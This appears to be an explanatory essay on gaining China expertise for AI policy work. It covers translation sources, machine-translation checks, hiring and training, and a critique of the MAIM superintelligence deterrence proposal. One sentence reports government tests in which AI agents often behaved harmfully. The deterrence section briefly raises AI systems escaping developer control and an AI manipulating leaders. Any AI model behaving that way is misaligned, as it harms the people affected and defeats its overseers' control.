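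Ding mostly translates what he has enjoyed reading. In Costigan's *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development* (2020), he said about half of his material came from new science and technology outlets that publish on WeChat. Every couple of months he lists ten recent articles and lets readers vote on which to translate, with paying readers' votes counting for more. The 365th issue of the ChinAI newsletter, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from summer 2026, was one of these lists. It included a government think tank's tests in which AI agents often behaved harmfully, and a correction of reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. Voluntary subscriptions pay for the work. In 2022 ChinAI had about 10,000 subscribers, of whom just over 180 paid. ChinAI is a good source on what Chinese engineers, companies and journalists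 are discussing, but a weaker one on what officials have decided.

For laws and plans, DigiChina and CSET are better places to start. DigiChina, at Stanford, has published translations of Chinese technology policy since 2017, with commentary by specialists. Most of its funding comes from the Ford Foundation. *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an early Stanford Cyber Policy Center interview with DigiChina's head, put its output at more than 80 translations and analyses. In June 2026 the newest item on its home page was from December 2025, so it seems to have slowed down.

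CSET, whose major donors include Open Philanthropy, has an in-house translation team managed by Ben Murphy, who worked at the CIA for 14 years. The team was still producing translations in 2026. *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists the team's translations of an AI policy for manufacturing and of the Party's priorities for the new five-year plan. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists the team's translations of a draft policy on training data and a plan for AI in education. ETO also runs Scout, a tool for finding Chinese-language technology news.

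*Interpret: China*, a translation project run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers foreign and economic policy as well as technology. CSIS launched it in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and now credits only Carnegie. The project has translated at least 335 texts, the latest of them from 2025 or after. CSIS chooses documents by their authors' standing, how widely others cite them, and whether they give the official line or a new argument that might influence policy.

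The Center for Strategic Translation concentrated on Party politics and strategy. Its parent, the American Governance Foundation, announced it in Palladium's *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022). According to The Scholar's Stage's *Introducing the Center for Strategic Translation*, every translation came with an essay on how authoritative the document was, and a glossary explained the slogans. The Center's director, Tanner Greer, is now deputy director of the Council on Foreign Relations' Open Source Observatory. The observatory is probably the Center's successor, since the 21st Century China Center's *Tanner Greer* describes it in almost the same words that others had used for the Center. It works on a much larger scale and has used AI to digitise, translate and analyse ten thousand Chinese government texts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Named One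 of Fast Company's Most Innovative Companies of 2026*.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that also advises Chinese AI developers, mostly writes its own summaries in English. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, which began in 2023, cover Chinese research, policy and company practice on severe risks. Its staff know many of the people they write about, which helps with accuracy but gives them a reason to be tactful.

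ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, is closer to journalism. It translated an interview with DeepSeek's founder in November 2024, two months before the company's success shocked investors, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. In 2025 it published more than 150 newsletter editions and about 100 podcasts, and had 65,000 subscribers, according to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*. It accepts only unrestricted funding, which has limited its hiring. ChinaTalk's *2023 in review* names advertisers and two philanthropic groups, the Andrew Marshall Foundation and Manifund, as its backers. Readers also pay for subscriptions. ChinaTalk was still publishing in October 2026.

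New projects keep appearing. An analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute started AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, in July 2026. But several of these projects depend on a single person or foundation, so it is wise to save a copy of any translation you cite.

### Selection bias

A translated text looks important because someone chose to translate it. Suppose Chinese authors publish 1,000 articles on AI in a month and 20 of them call for a race with the United States. If translators choose ten of those 20 and ten of the other 980, then even with perfect translations, half of the articles in English will call for a race, compared with 2 percent of the originals.

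*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a 2026 study of CSIS's Interpret: China archive, compared 335 Chinese texts with their translations. It concluded that mistranslation had little effect on the archive's picture of China. The choice and framing of texts mattered more, repeatedly presenting China in terms of security competition and economic development. Because the sample contains only texts that CSIS chose, it can't show how far the archive differs from Chinese writing as a whole. CSIS also writes for people in foreign policy, who have good reason to want texts on these subjects.

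A translation can correct one mistake about Chinese opinion but lead readers into another, such as assuming that one author's view is widely shared. Ding's *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019) gives the example of Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University who argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. His article disproves the claim that nobody in China worried about strong AI, but it can't show how many of his colleagues agreed.

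Before citing a translated text as evidence of what "China" thinks, a researcher should find out what post the author holds and who else in China cites the text. The researcher can also search Chinese sites for untranslated articles on the same subject and run 20 of them, chosen at random, through machine translation. This takes an afternoon and gives a rough idea of how typical the first text is.

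### What machine translation does well and badly

Current AI models can translate a 50-page Chinese plan into fluent English in minutes, list every use of a term in it, and compare two drafts of a rule. That makes them very useful for finding documents and getting the gist of them.

A machine translation can be safer to rely on than the Chinese government's own English version. Sabine Mokry compared the Chinese and English versions of 91 foreign-policy statements. In 70 percent of the substantive differences between them, the Chinese version signalled "more illegitimate ambitions", according to the Lowy Institute's *Lost in translation*. What counts as illegitimate is a matter of judgment, but people who read only the official English will tend to get the milder version, while a machine translation is at least based on the Chinese text.

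Errors in machine translation are now harder to notice because the English reads so well. Some come from grammar. The phrase 建设国家实验室 ("build national laboratory") has no subject, tense or plural, so it could mean that the government has built a national laboratory or that companies will build several. Context usually makes the meaning clear, but the model has to choose a reading even when the context doesn't help. Chinese terms with two meanings, such as those for AGI and for safety, cause the same problem.

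Political formulas can mislead even when translated correctly. During Australia's diplomatic freeze with China in 2020–22, Chinese officials repeatedly said that both sides should "meet each other halfway". The phrase suggests shared responsibility, but the Lowy article explains that in practice officials use it to blame the other country and demand that it change course. Omissions can also mislead. After the May 2026 summit, the White House described a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", and Beijing's version left those words out, as Seth reported. Even with a perfect translation of the Chinese text, a reader would have to compare it with the American one to notice the omission.

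General accuracy scores for machine translation are of limited help, because they average over whole texts and a policy argument may depend on one word. A research team can run a more relevant test using documents that CSET or DigiChina has translated. The team would pick 60 sentences containing the terms it cares about, have a model translate the Chinese, and ask someone who reads Chinese to mark where the model's translation differs in meaning from the published one. The published translations should be newer than the model, which might otherwise have learned them in training. Even if the reader found no errors, the true error rate for such sentences could be as high as 5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

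### Too few readers to check the machine

Checks like these need people who read Chinese, and the Lowy article argues that Australian intelligence doesn't have enough of them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, uses AI to pick out what is valuable from large volumes of data. Human analysts couldn't read it all, since China's state news agency Xinhua alone publishes about 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages. But ASD has also been advertising several jobs for Mandarin speakers, and few Australians are qualified. The article's author was the only person who turned up for a Chinese exam in Sydney, and in 2015 fewer than 400 students without a Chinese family background took Chinese in their final year of school.

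This is better evidence of a shortage in Australian schools than of one inside ASD, and the article gives no example of something that ASD's system missed. Nor does it report a test of any model on "meet each other halfway", a phrase that a current model might well explain correctly if someone asked. The risk is greater in automated sorting, because nobody asks the system to explain the phrase and analysts see only the documents it selects. If analysts all use the same tool, they will also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. An organisation with only one reader of Chinese should have that person read a random sample of the rejected documents as well as the selected ones.

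### Checking a translation on which an argument depends

Most machine translations don't need a careful check, because no important argument depends on them. For those that do, the following steps will catch most errors.

1. *Find the words that matter.* Write down the claim that the argument needs and identify the few Chinese words that would undermine it if they meant something else.
2. *Get the original.* Download the Chinese text from the body that issued it, including annexes, and keep a copy.
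3. *Use two models from different developers.* Give each the whole document, since a sentence on its own lacks context. Ask for the Chinese beside each key term, any other plausible readings, and a list of the subjects, tenses and plurals that the model had to supply. Don't mention which reading would suit the argument. If the models disagree, something needs attention, but agreement is only weak reassurance because they learned from much of the same text.
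4. *Compare with human translations.* Look for the key terms in the work of CSET and DigiChina, and in earlier documents from the same Chinese body.
5. *Don't rely on translating the English back into Chinese.* If a model turns 安全 into "security", translating it back will give 安全 again. The match looks perfect even if the author meant "safety".
6. *Ask a person.* Show the Chinese passage to someone who reads the language and knows the policy area, and ask what it means before explaining the argument. For a few sentences this should take less than an hour. A fluent speaker who doesn't follow Chinese politics may take a formula literally, just as a model might.
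7. *Let readers check.* Print the Chinese beside the English, and state which model translated it, when, and who reviewed it.

If two readings are still possible, the author should check whether the argument holds under both. If it holds under only one, or if nobody who reads Chinese was available to review the translation, the author should say so next to the claim.

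## Hiring specialists, training researchers or working together

An organisation that needs more than an occasional check on a Chinese document can get China expertise in five ways. Employers publish little about these costs, so the table below uses assumed figures of $150,000 a year for a researcher, including overheads, and $150 an hour for a reviewer. The times are also rough guesses, apart from the 88 weeks of language training.

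| Route | Time before it helps | Cost on these assumptions | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an area-studies graduate and teach them about AI | Six months, half of each week spent learning | $37,500 of salary | The graduate repeats technical claims without being able to test them |
| Train an AI researcher in Chinese | 88 weeks full-time | About $254,000 of salary, plus tuition | The researcher leaves, or stops at a level too low for policy documents |
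| Pair a China specialist with an AI specialist | Three months for one paper | $37,500 for the second author | Each writes half, and nobody checks the claims that need both |
| Retain outside reviewers | Two to four weeks | $4,500 for two people at 15 hours each | They see the draft too late to change its question |
| Fund a specialist group of four | One to two years | $600,000 a year | Colleagues stop learning about China, and the group closes when its grant ends |

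An organisation could buy 56 reviews for the price of training one researcher in Chinese. Training therefore makes sense only for someone who will use Chinese most weeks for years. Reviews are much more useful if the reviewer spends the first few hours on the outline, when the author can still drop a bad premise.

Teaching AI to a China specialist is usually the better option, because someone who writes about policy can do so without being able to build a model, as long as they know what a training run costs and what a benchmark score means, and keep learning as the technology changes. Otherwise they may make mistakes like the US-China commission's reference to "ChatGPT-3".

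### How long it takes to learn Chinese

The State Department's Foreign Service Institute teaches languages to American diplomats. In 2021 it put the usual time to reach professional proficiency in Mandarin at 88 weeks, or 2,200 class hours, compared with 30 weeks for French. Someone who took five hours of Mandarin lessons a week alongside a job would need more than eight years to complete the same number of hours.

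A researcher who stops halfway through language training gets less than half the benefit. GAO's *Foreign Language Proficiency Has Improved, but Efforts to Reduce Gaps Need Evaluation* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the first 44 weeks bring a diplomat to "limited working" proficiency, enough for routine social needs and concrete topics. The second 44 weeks, usually overseas, bring them to the professional level. A researcher who stops after a year will be able to hold everyday conversations in Chinese but will struggle to read a State Council plan.

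The auditors also collected examples of how good Chinese helped officials do their jobs. A visa officer in China grew suspicious of an applicant and looked up the employer's website. The English version was nondescript, but the Chinese version showed that the company worked on ballistic missiles. Economic officers found nuances in a Chinese economic plan that revealed how committed the government was to market reform. Machine translation would now reveal the missile work but might miss the nuances in the plan. Officials in China told the auditors that even professional proficiency is not enough to follow social media, which takes near-native skill.

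In 2013 the State Department's inspector general put the cost of language training at $105,000 to $480,000 per person, according to WTOP's *State Department failing to spend foreign language training money wisely* (2013). The Washington Examiner's *State Department wastes language training funds while neglecting high-risk embassies* adds that the cost depended on the language's difficulty. Mandarin is in the hardest group, so training in it probably cost close to the top of that range. American prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since then. A think tank could pay less, because it wouldn't have to post its student abroad on a diplomat's terms.

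The inspector general also found that some posts required a language the job didn't need, while others had no language requirement even though the job called for one. The State Department also wastes some of its training by moving officers between countries. GAO reports that it generally limits tours to two or three years and doesn't encourage officers to serve consecutive tours in the same country. One official told the auditors this was partly out of fear that officers would start to see issues from the host country's side. A research organisation has a similar problem if it trains someone for two years on a three-year grant, because only one funded year remains to use the training.

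In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Jeffrey Ding, founder of the ChinAI newsletter, was asked for careers advice and said he was "a little bit agnostic" about whether to learn Mandarin. He recommended investing heavily in it to people who already had some Chinese, had a passion to learn it or liked learning languages. About 60 percent of his own reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin. He compared relying on English coverage to following Silicon Valley through a German magazine, which might have three people covering it. But he knew people who had done well by reading and synthesising the best English-language analysis, and he expected machine translation to help them.

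Machine translation has improved enormously since 2020, which strengthens the case for the second path, though it helps less with interviewing officials or checking a disputed phrase. Ding's other advice has held up better. He told would-be specialists not to study China in isolation and to read the general academic literature in their field. He spent about half his own time on technology and great-power competition more broadly.

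### Fifteen China researchers on doing the work well

Around 2022, several members of a China-focused group in the effective altruism movement interviewed 15 academically trained researchers, 12 at universities and three at think tanks, to learn what good research on China requires. Twelve of the 15 were men, and most worked in the Netherlands, Denmark or the UK, with one in the United States. Their fields included law, history, anthropology, domestic politics and foreign policy, but not AI.

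Many of the researchers warned against the unitary-actor assumption, the idea that a country acts like one person with one plan. A common version is that every decision traces back to Xi Jinping. One interviewee said that Xi's day has only 24 hours and that the Party has more than 90 million other members. Others complained of moralising, the urge to show that China is good or bad before finding out what is happening there.

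The other two biases they named lead to opposite errors. Essentialism means explaining what people do by a supposed national character, as when students write that the Chinese do something because Confucianism says so. Using Western templates means assuming that China will follow Europe's path, in which prosperity leads to interest groups and then to several political parties. A researcher who tries hard to avoid one of these biases can easily slip into the other. In AI governance, the first error might be to assume that Chinese companies obey the state because their culture values obedience, and the second to assume that they lobby it just as American companies lobby Congress.

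The interviewees disagreed about how much Chinese a researcher needs. Nearly all thought it important for most kinds of work, and one said English is enough for understanding existing scholarship but almost never for adding to it. Another said researchers don't need to be very advanced. Some wanted them to be able to converse at a professional level, while one thought spoken Chinese was becoming less important. Part of the disagreement comes from the interviewees' fields, since historians work mostly by reading and anthropologists mostly by talking to people. Most doubted that assistants or machine translation could fully make up for weak Chinese, because a researcher needs the context to know what to ask. The interviewees had spent years learning the language, which may incline them to think it necessary, and they spoke before the current generation of AI translation.

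They also disagreed about self-censorship. Some said that everyone who works on China practises it to keep their access to the country. Another replied that critical findings are easier to publish in academic journals, and one said an editor had wanted a harsher chapter than the evidence supported. One researcher spent the first six months of a year's fieldwork getting access and did no interviews in that time. An organisation that sends someone to China for three months should probably choose a person who already has contacts there.

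The interviewers acknowledged that they found most of the researchers through their own networks, had little training in interviewing, and chose which quotations to publish largely by what interested them. They called the sample unrepresentative and warned that some of the advice might be wrong. The four biases are still a useful checklist for reviewers, but the interviews can't show how common each one is, or whether they are more common in AI governance research than in other fields.

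### Area studies and the disciplines

The same interviews describe two camps in the study of China. Scholars in area studies, who are more common in Europe, want to understand the country in its own terms. Scholars in disciplines such as political science, who are more common in the United States, use China as a case for studying general questions, such as how central governments control provinces. Several interviewees thought the disciplines had more money and more of the top scholars, and found it easier to publish.

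Most interviewees valued both approaches, but one said that scholars in the disciplines look down on area studies as naive about theory, while area specialists see those scholars as obsessed with method and ignorant of China. Some area specialists reportedly write sham methodology sections to get grants and publications. Training in both also takes time, and one scholar had spent so long learning about China that their grounding in methods was weaker than an ordinary anthropologist's. But another interviewee thought many young scholars now meet both standards far better than people did 20 or 30 years ago.

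Which kind of researcher an employer should hire depends on the research question. Someone from area studies is more likely to notice that a slogan is old or that a ministry lacks the authority to do what it proposes. Someone trained in a discipline such as political science is better prepared to estimate what share of China's research budget goes to AI, which requires sampling and stating a margin of error. A typical mistake for an area specialist is to treat something every large bureaucracy does as uniquely Chinese. A political scientist may instead build a stereotype into a sophisticated model and get results that repeat it.

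A degree title is a poor guide to these skills, so a short work test is worth running. The employer could give candidates an untranslated Chinese document of two or three pages and an English claim based on it. Candidates would write one page on whether the claim holds, how sure they are and what would change their minds. An employer with no staff who read Chinese should pay an outside specialist to mark the answers, because otherwise it will tend to hire whoever sounds most confident about China in English.

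### Units and hires

RAND, a large American policy research organisation, set up a specialist unit. RAND's *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024) announced a centre to study China's internal politics, decision-making, economy and technology investment. Its first director has a master's degree in modern Chinese studies and had worked in Beijing. The associate director, Jennifer Staats, had worked in national security at the White House and the Pentagon, according to ORCA's *Dr. Jennifer Staats*. RAND put the centre in its Global and Emerging Risks division, which also does much of RAND's AI research. A RAND advertisement for technical AI policy researchers accepted degrees in China studies as well as computer science, though a degree in one doesn't provide training in the other.

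The Carnegie Endowment has a smaller unit that works only on Chinese AI. Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* lists ten people, but two are visiting researchers, two are nonresident scholars and two others run wider programmes, so ten salaries would be a poor estimate of what a similar unit would cost. Its directors have different backgrounds. Matt Sheehan lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and worked as a news correspondent for part of that time, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*. Scott Singer has a doctorate in international relations, studied Chinese in Taipei and was lead writer of the report that informed California's frontier AI law, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer*.

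The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, includes China in its work on international strategy. Among its researchers, Karson Elmgren came from RAND, CSET and OpenAI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Karson Elmgren*. According to IAPS's *Clarissa Koh* and *Oliver Guest*, Koh had worked on trade and AI policy for Singapore's government, and Guest had studied modern languages and then security studies.

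IAPS also uses joint authorship. Guest wrote the study of China's AI safety association with Singer and Elmgren, and Carnegie published it. He also co-wrote a comparison of American and Chinese AI governance for RAND. Such papers let a small institute use expertise it couldn't afford to employ. They work best when both authors can challenge the whole argument, which is easier if each knows a little of the other's subject. An AI researcher can learn that much about China without knowing Chinese. The *China x AI Reference List* recommends parts of Sebastian Heilmann's *China's Political System*, especially its chapter on how policy gets made.

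Oxford has produced several people with both kinds of training. Singer co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, which Just Security's *Scott Singer* describes as a research group that tries to reduce structural risks in US-China relations. The lab's director, Kayla Blomquist, was an American diplomat in China, is professionally fluent in Mandarin and has been a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist*. Zilan Qian is now a researcher at both GovAI and Carnegie. Kevin Wei, of the university's AI Governance Initiative, has a master's in machine learning and studied Chinese AI policy in Beijing on a Schwarzman scholarship, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kevin Wei*. That scholarship pays for a one-year degree taught in English, so an AI researcher can spend time in China without first studying Mandarin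 for 88 weeks.

Two other groups are useful more for their contacts than for their papers. The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Concordia AI has contacts among the Chinese developers it advises. Either group can tell a think tank things it wouldn't find in documents, though the Safe AI Forum has as much reason as Concordia to be tactful in public.

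AI companies can pay far more than the $150,000 assumed above. Anthropic advertised a salary of $265,000 to $295,000 for a *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* with at least seven years' experience to track foreign AI development and brief American officials. It wanted strong skills in Mandarin-language research methods and tools, but called the ability to read Mandarin only "a strong plus". It also favoured people from investment banks and hedge funds, which suggests that it cared at least as much about Chinese industry as about Chinese politics. The advertisement came down on 31 March 2026, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic hired anyone.

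These biographies show which routes can succeed but not how often they do, because people who learned Chinese and then failed to find a post don't appear on staff pages. Most of the people whose path is clear went to China or learned Chinese before they specialised in AI. Ding did too. Wiblin and Harris report that he learned the technical side in an Oxford student group that teamed machine-learning doctoral students with people like him.

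### The case for this career and the case against

80,000 Hours recommends China-related AI work to people who are especially well suited to it. Its main argument is that every country benefits when one makes AI safer, but the country doing the work bears the burden, so each will do too little unless they coordinate. Rivalry and ideology make the United States and China unlikely to coordinate on their own. 80,000 Hours also cites growing interest in AI safety at Chinese universities and the many other uses for China expertise if the AI work doesn't succeed.

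The guide's claim that few people do this work rests on little evidence. The guide estimated that about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West in 2021. It had counted staff at GovAI and one other Western organisation, and found that three of 60 worked on China. That share, 5 percent, would give 50 people in a field of 1,000, but the count left out everyone at Chinese institutions. Carnegie's and RAND's units suggest that the field has grown since, though it is surely still small.

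80,000 Hours argues that the typical person who enters the career will have little impact. Four things have to be true for someone to make a large difference: they are in a position to influence an important decision, they have the judgment to improve it, AI turns out to matter as much as people fear, and coordination is possible but wouldn't have happened anyway. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time. 80,000 Hours still recommends the career because it thinks the impact could be very large when all four hold. Someone who doubts that has reason to give more weight to the backup options.

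The work can also do harm. One person acting alone can harm everyone else in the field, for example by leaking what a Chinese official said at a private meeting, so that the official's colleagues stop coming. Someone who takes a safety job at a Chinese AI company may mostly help it build stronger models faster. A compromise that makes cooperation easier may also help people who want to use AI for surveillance. 80,000 Hours advises people to build a good network, consult it, and avoid acting unilaterally even when they feel sure they are right. Employers can apply this advice by having new staff get approval from someone experienced before approaching Chinese officials.

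Researchers can spend years preparing to work on China and then lose access to the country for political reasons. In March 2021 China sanctioned the think tank MERICS, barring its staff from travelling there and the institute from doing business there. Spending time in China can also rule people out of some government jobs at home. 80,000 Hours, which says its guide rests on "a shallow investigation", suggests that anyone considering a move to China first ask people at the organisations where they might later want to work.

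## Testing AI deterrence proposals against nuclear strategy

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from acting by convincing it that it will lose more than it gains. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a version for superintelligence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

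People with national-security knowledge can test that comparison. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr did so the same month and concluded that MAIM would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks has since answered them and other critics, and RAND strategists have proposed alternatives.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, go through the reasoning again for their critics. It has five steps.

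1. *Sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance.* A state with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way around their nuclear weapons.
2. *A small lead could quickly become a large one.* This could happen once AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, which Hendrycks calls an "intelligence recursion". The developers might also lose control of the result, which would threaten every country, including their own.
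3. *Rivals would see such a project as a threat to their survival.* Russia, for example, would not believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.
4. *Rivals could disrupt it.* The largest data centres are hard to hide or put underground, security at most AI labs is lax, and a few fragile supply chains provide the best chips.
5. *The threat would therefore deter.* States that expected sabotage would avoid the most alarming projects, or accept inspections.

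*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and missile strikes to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The idea of threatening force against data centres had already appeared in the AI safety community. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

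A strategist would separate the prediction that states will behave as deterrence proposals describe from the advice that they should. Delaney makes this distinction in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimates how likely the prediction is to hold, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

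These are one researcher's guesses, but the breakdown shows which experts to ask about each step. Delaney treats China as a unitary actor, an assumption he calls "somewhat accurate", but someone in the party-state would have to notice the danger, recommend attacking a nuclear power and get the attack approved. He acknowledges that Beijing might not notice in time, given Chinese doubts about language models.

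### What made nuclear deterrence stable

Nuclear weapons changed strategy because they let a country destroy a rival's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon explains the consequences in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very hard for anyone to invade.

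Nuclear deterrence works only if a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack. Leaders who could lose their whole arsenal in one strike would be tempted to use it at the first sign of danger. Submarines and mobile launchers reduce that temptation, because leaders who receive an unclear warning can wait and still retaliate.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who both work on AI policy at IAPS, list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that MAIM doesn't clearly meet any of them. The table below covers the main conditions and adds the difference in timing between MAD and MAIM.

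| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable forces | Enough weapons survive a first strike to destroy the attacker | A rival that gets superintelligence first might be able to block any attack |
| Timing | Retaliation comes after an attack | Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds |
| Attribution | The victim knows who launched the missiles | A missile strike is easy to trace, but a cyberattack may not be |
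| Threshold | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves in many small steps |
| Effect | Near-certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. Under MAD a government loses little by waiting for better evidence, but under MAIM it could lose its only chance to act, so it has a reason to strike early, when it knows least about the rival's project. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". MAIM would make striking first the policy, whereas Cold War peace rested on neither side being able to win by doing so.

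Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They call MAIM "preemption", compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. They are right that a policy can work without resembling MAD. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use in response. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues distinguishes a preemptive attack, which comes just before an enemy attack, from a preventive one, which a state launches because it would rather fight now than later. Preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project looks mostly preventive, so a government would find it harder to justify than the word "preemption" suggests.

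### Objections and Hendrycks's replies

*There is no clear threshold.* Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can improve considerably after training, so a foreign government would find it even harder to judge its abilities. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the threshold and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that vague threats can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that the US might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has brought down the power grid.

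The cyberattack example is a good argument that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. But it also counts against MAIM, because if a vague threat protects the power grid, it could well protect data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue that China might not dare to attack a data centre in the United States.

*Victims may not know who attacked them.* Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is. They are right about the risk, but they also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A rival that thinks the damage was an accident, or blames another country, won't get that warning.

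*The attacks might not work.* Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr thought the threat wasn't credible because, as Mazarr wrote in a later essay, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. On the other side, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the weak security and fragile supply chains of current projects. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks, since disrupting one training run is much easier than disabling a whole industry. But developers can restart a disrupted run from a saved copy. MIRI also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, American and Chinese players slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

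Delaying American projects might be enough, because the threat to a rival comes from the gap between the two countries. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind in 2022–25, so a six-month delay would roughly have closed the gap. This assumes that the United States wouldn't sabotage Chinese projects in return, but players in the war games did.

A government that refrains from nuclear war keeps its cities, but under MAIM a government that gives up its AI project loses as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if the rival carried on, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings. Others could then consider "sober next steps".

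This reply weakens the original claim, since slowing a rival is not the same as deterring it. The "next steps" would presumably be attacks beyond the project, which are the hardest to threaten credibly against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja could make a better argument from their own threshold. A country that gave up only fully automated research would keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would lose much less by stopping than it would from a campaign of sabotage. But this argument holds only if both governments can tell automated research from ordinary research.

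*MAIM would make a crisis more dangerous.* Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which would add agreed stages of escalation, talks and inspections. A frightened government could indeed attack without any doctrine, but a declared doctrine would also give both sides a reason to prepare attacks and to expect them. MIRI also finds a circularity in MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat. Spying might provide that information, though AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns of false alarms and missed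 signs.

Governments may not see AI this way, because training a large model is normal today and bombing a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that norms change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little justification to spy on rivals' AI projects and prepare attacks. But a government that prepares an attack may never order it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. This fits what the physicist Steve Hsu heard in China. A China specialist could assess it better than a deterrence specialist.

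### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon disputes the first step of the argument for MAIM, the claim that superintelligence would bring dominance. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would end nuclear deterrence only if it let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

For the strike to work, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse realistically. Even a very capable AI therefore couldn't give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, or by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy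 to detect in the oceans, the defender could move its missile submarines into large lakes.

A perfect defence would be harder still, because missiles can change course unpredictably and nuclear weapons don't have to travel by missile. Worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. New weapons also take time to deploy, because a state has to build factories for them and train soldiers to use them, and rivals can respond in the meantime.

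If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China could conquer the other by getting to AGI first, so neither would need to race at any cost or sabotage the other's data centres for fear of conquest. He worries more about terrorists with biological weapons and about propaganda that destroys public trust.

Fearon's argument covers only the dangers posed by a state that controls its AI. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. But loss of control is one of MAIM's main reasons for sabotage, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would not restrain an AI system that nobody controls. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks such a power fanciful. Leaders might also attack because they wrongly believed a rival was about to make their nuclear weapons useless. Mueller stresses that such beliefs affect stability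 more than the true state of the technology does.

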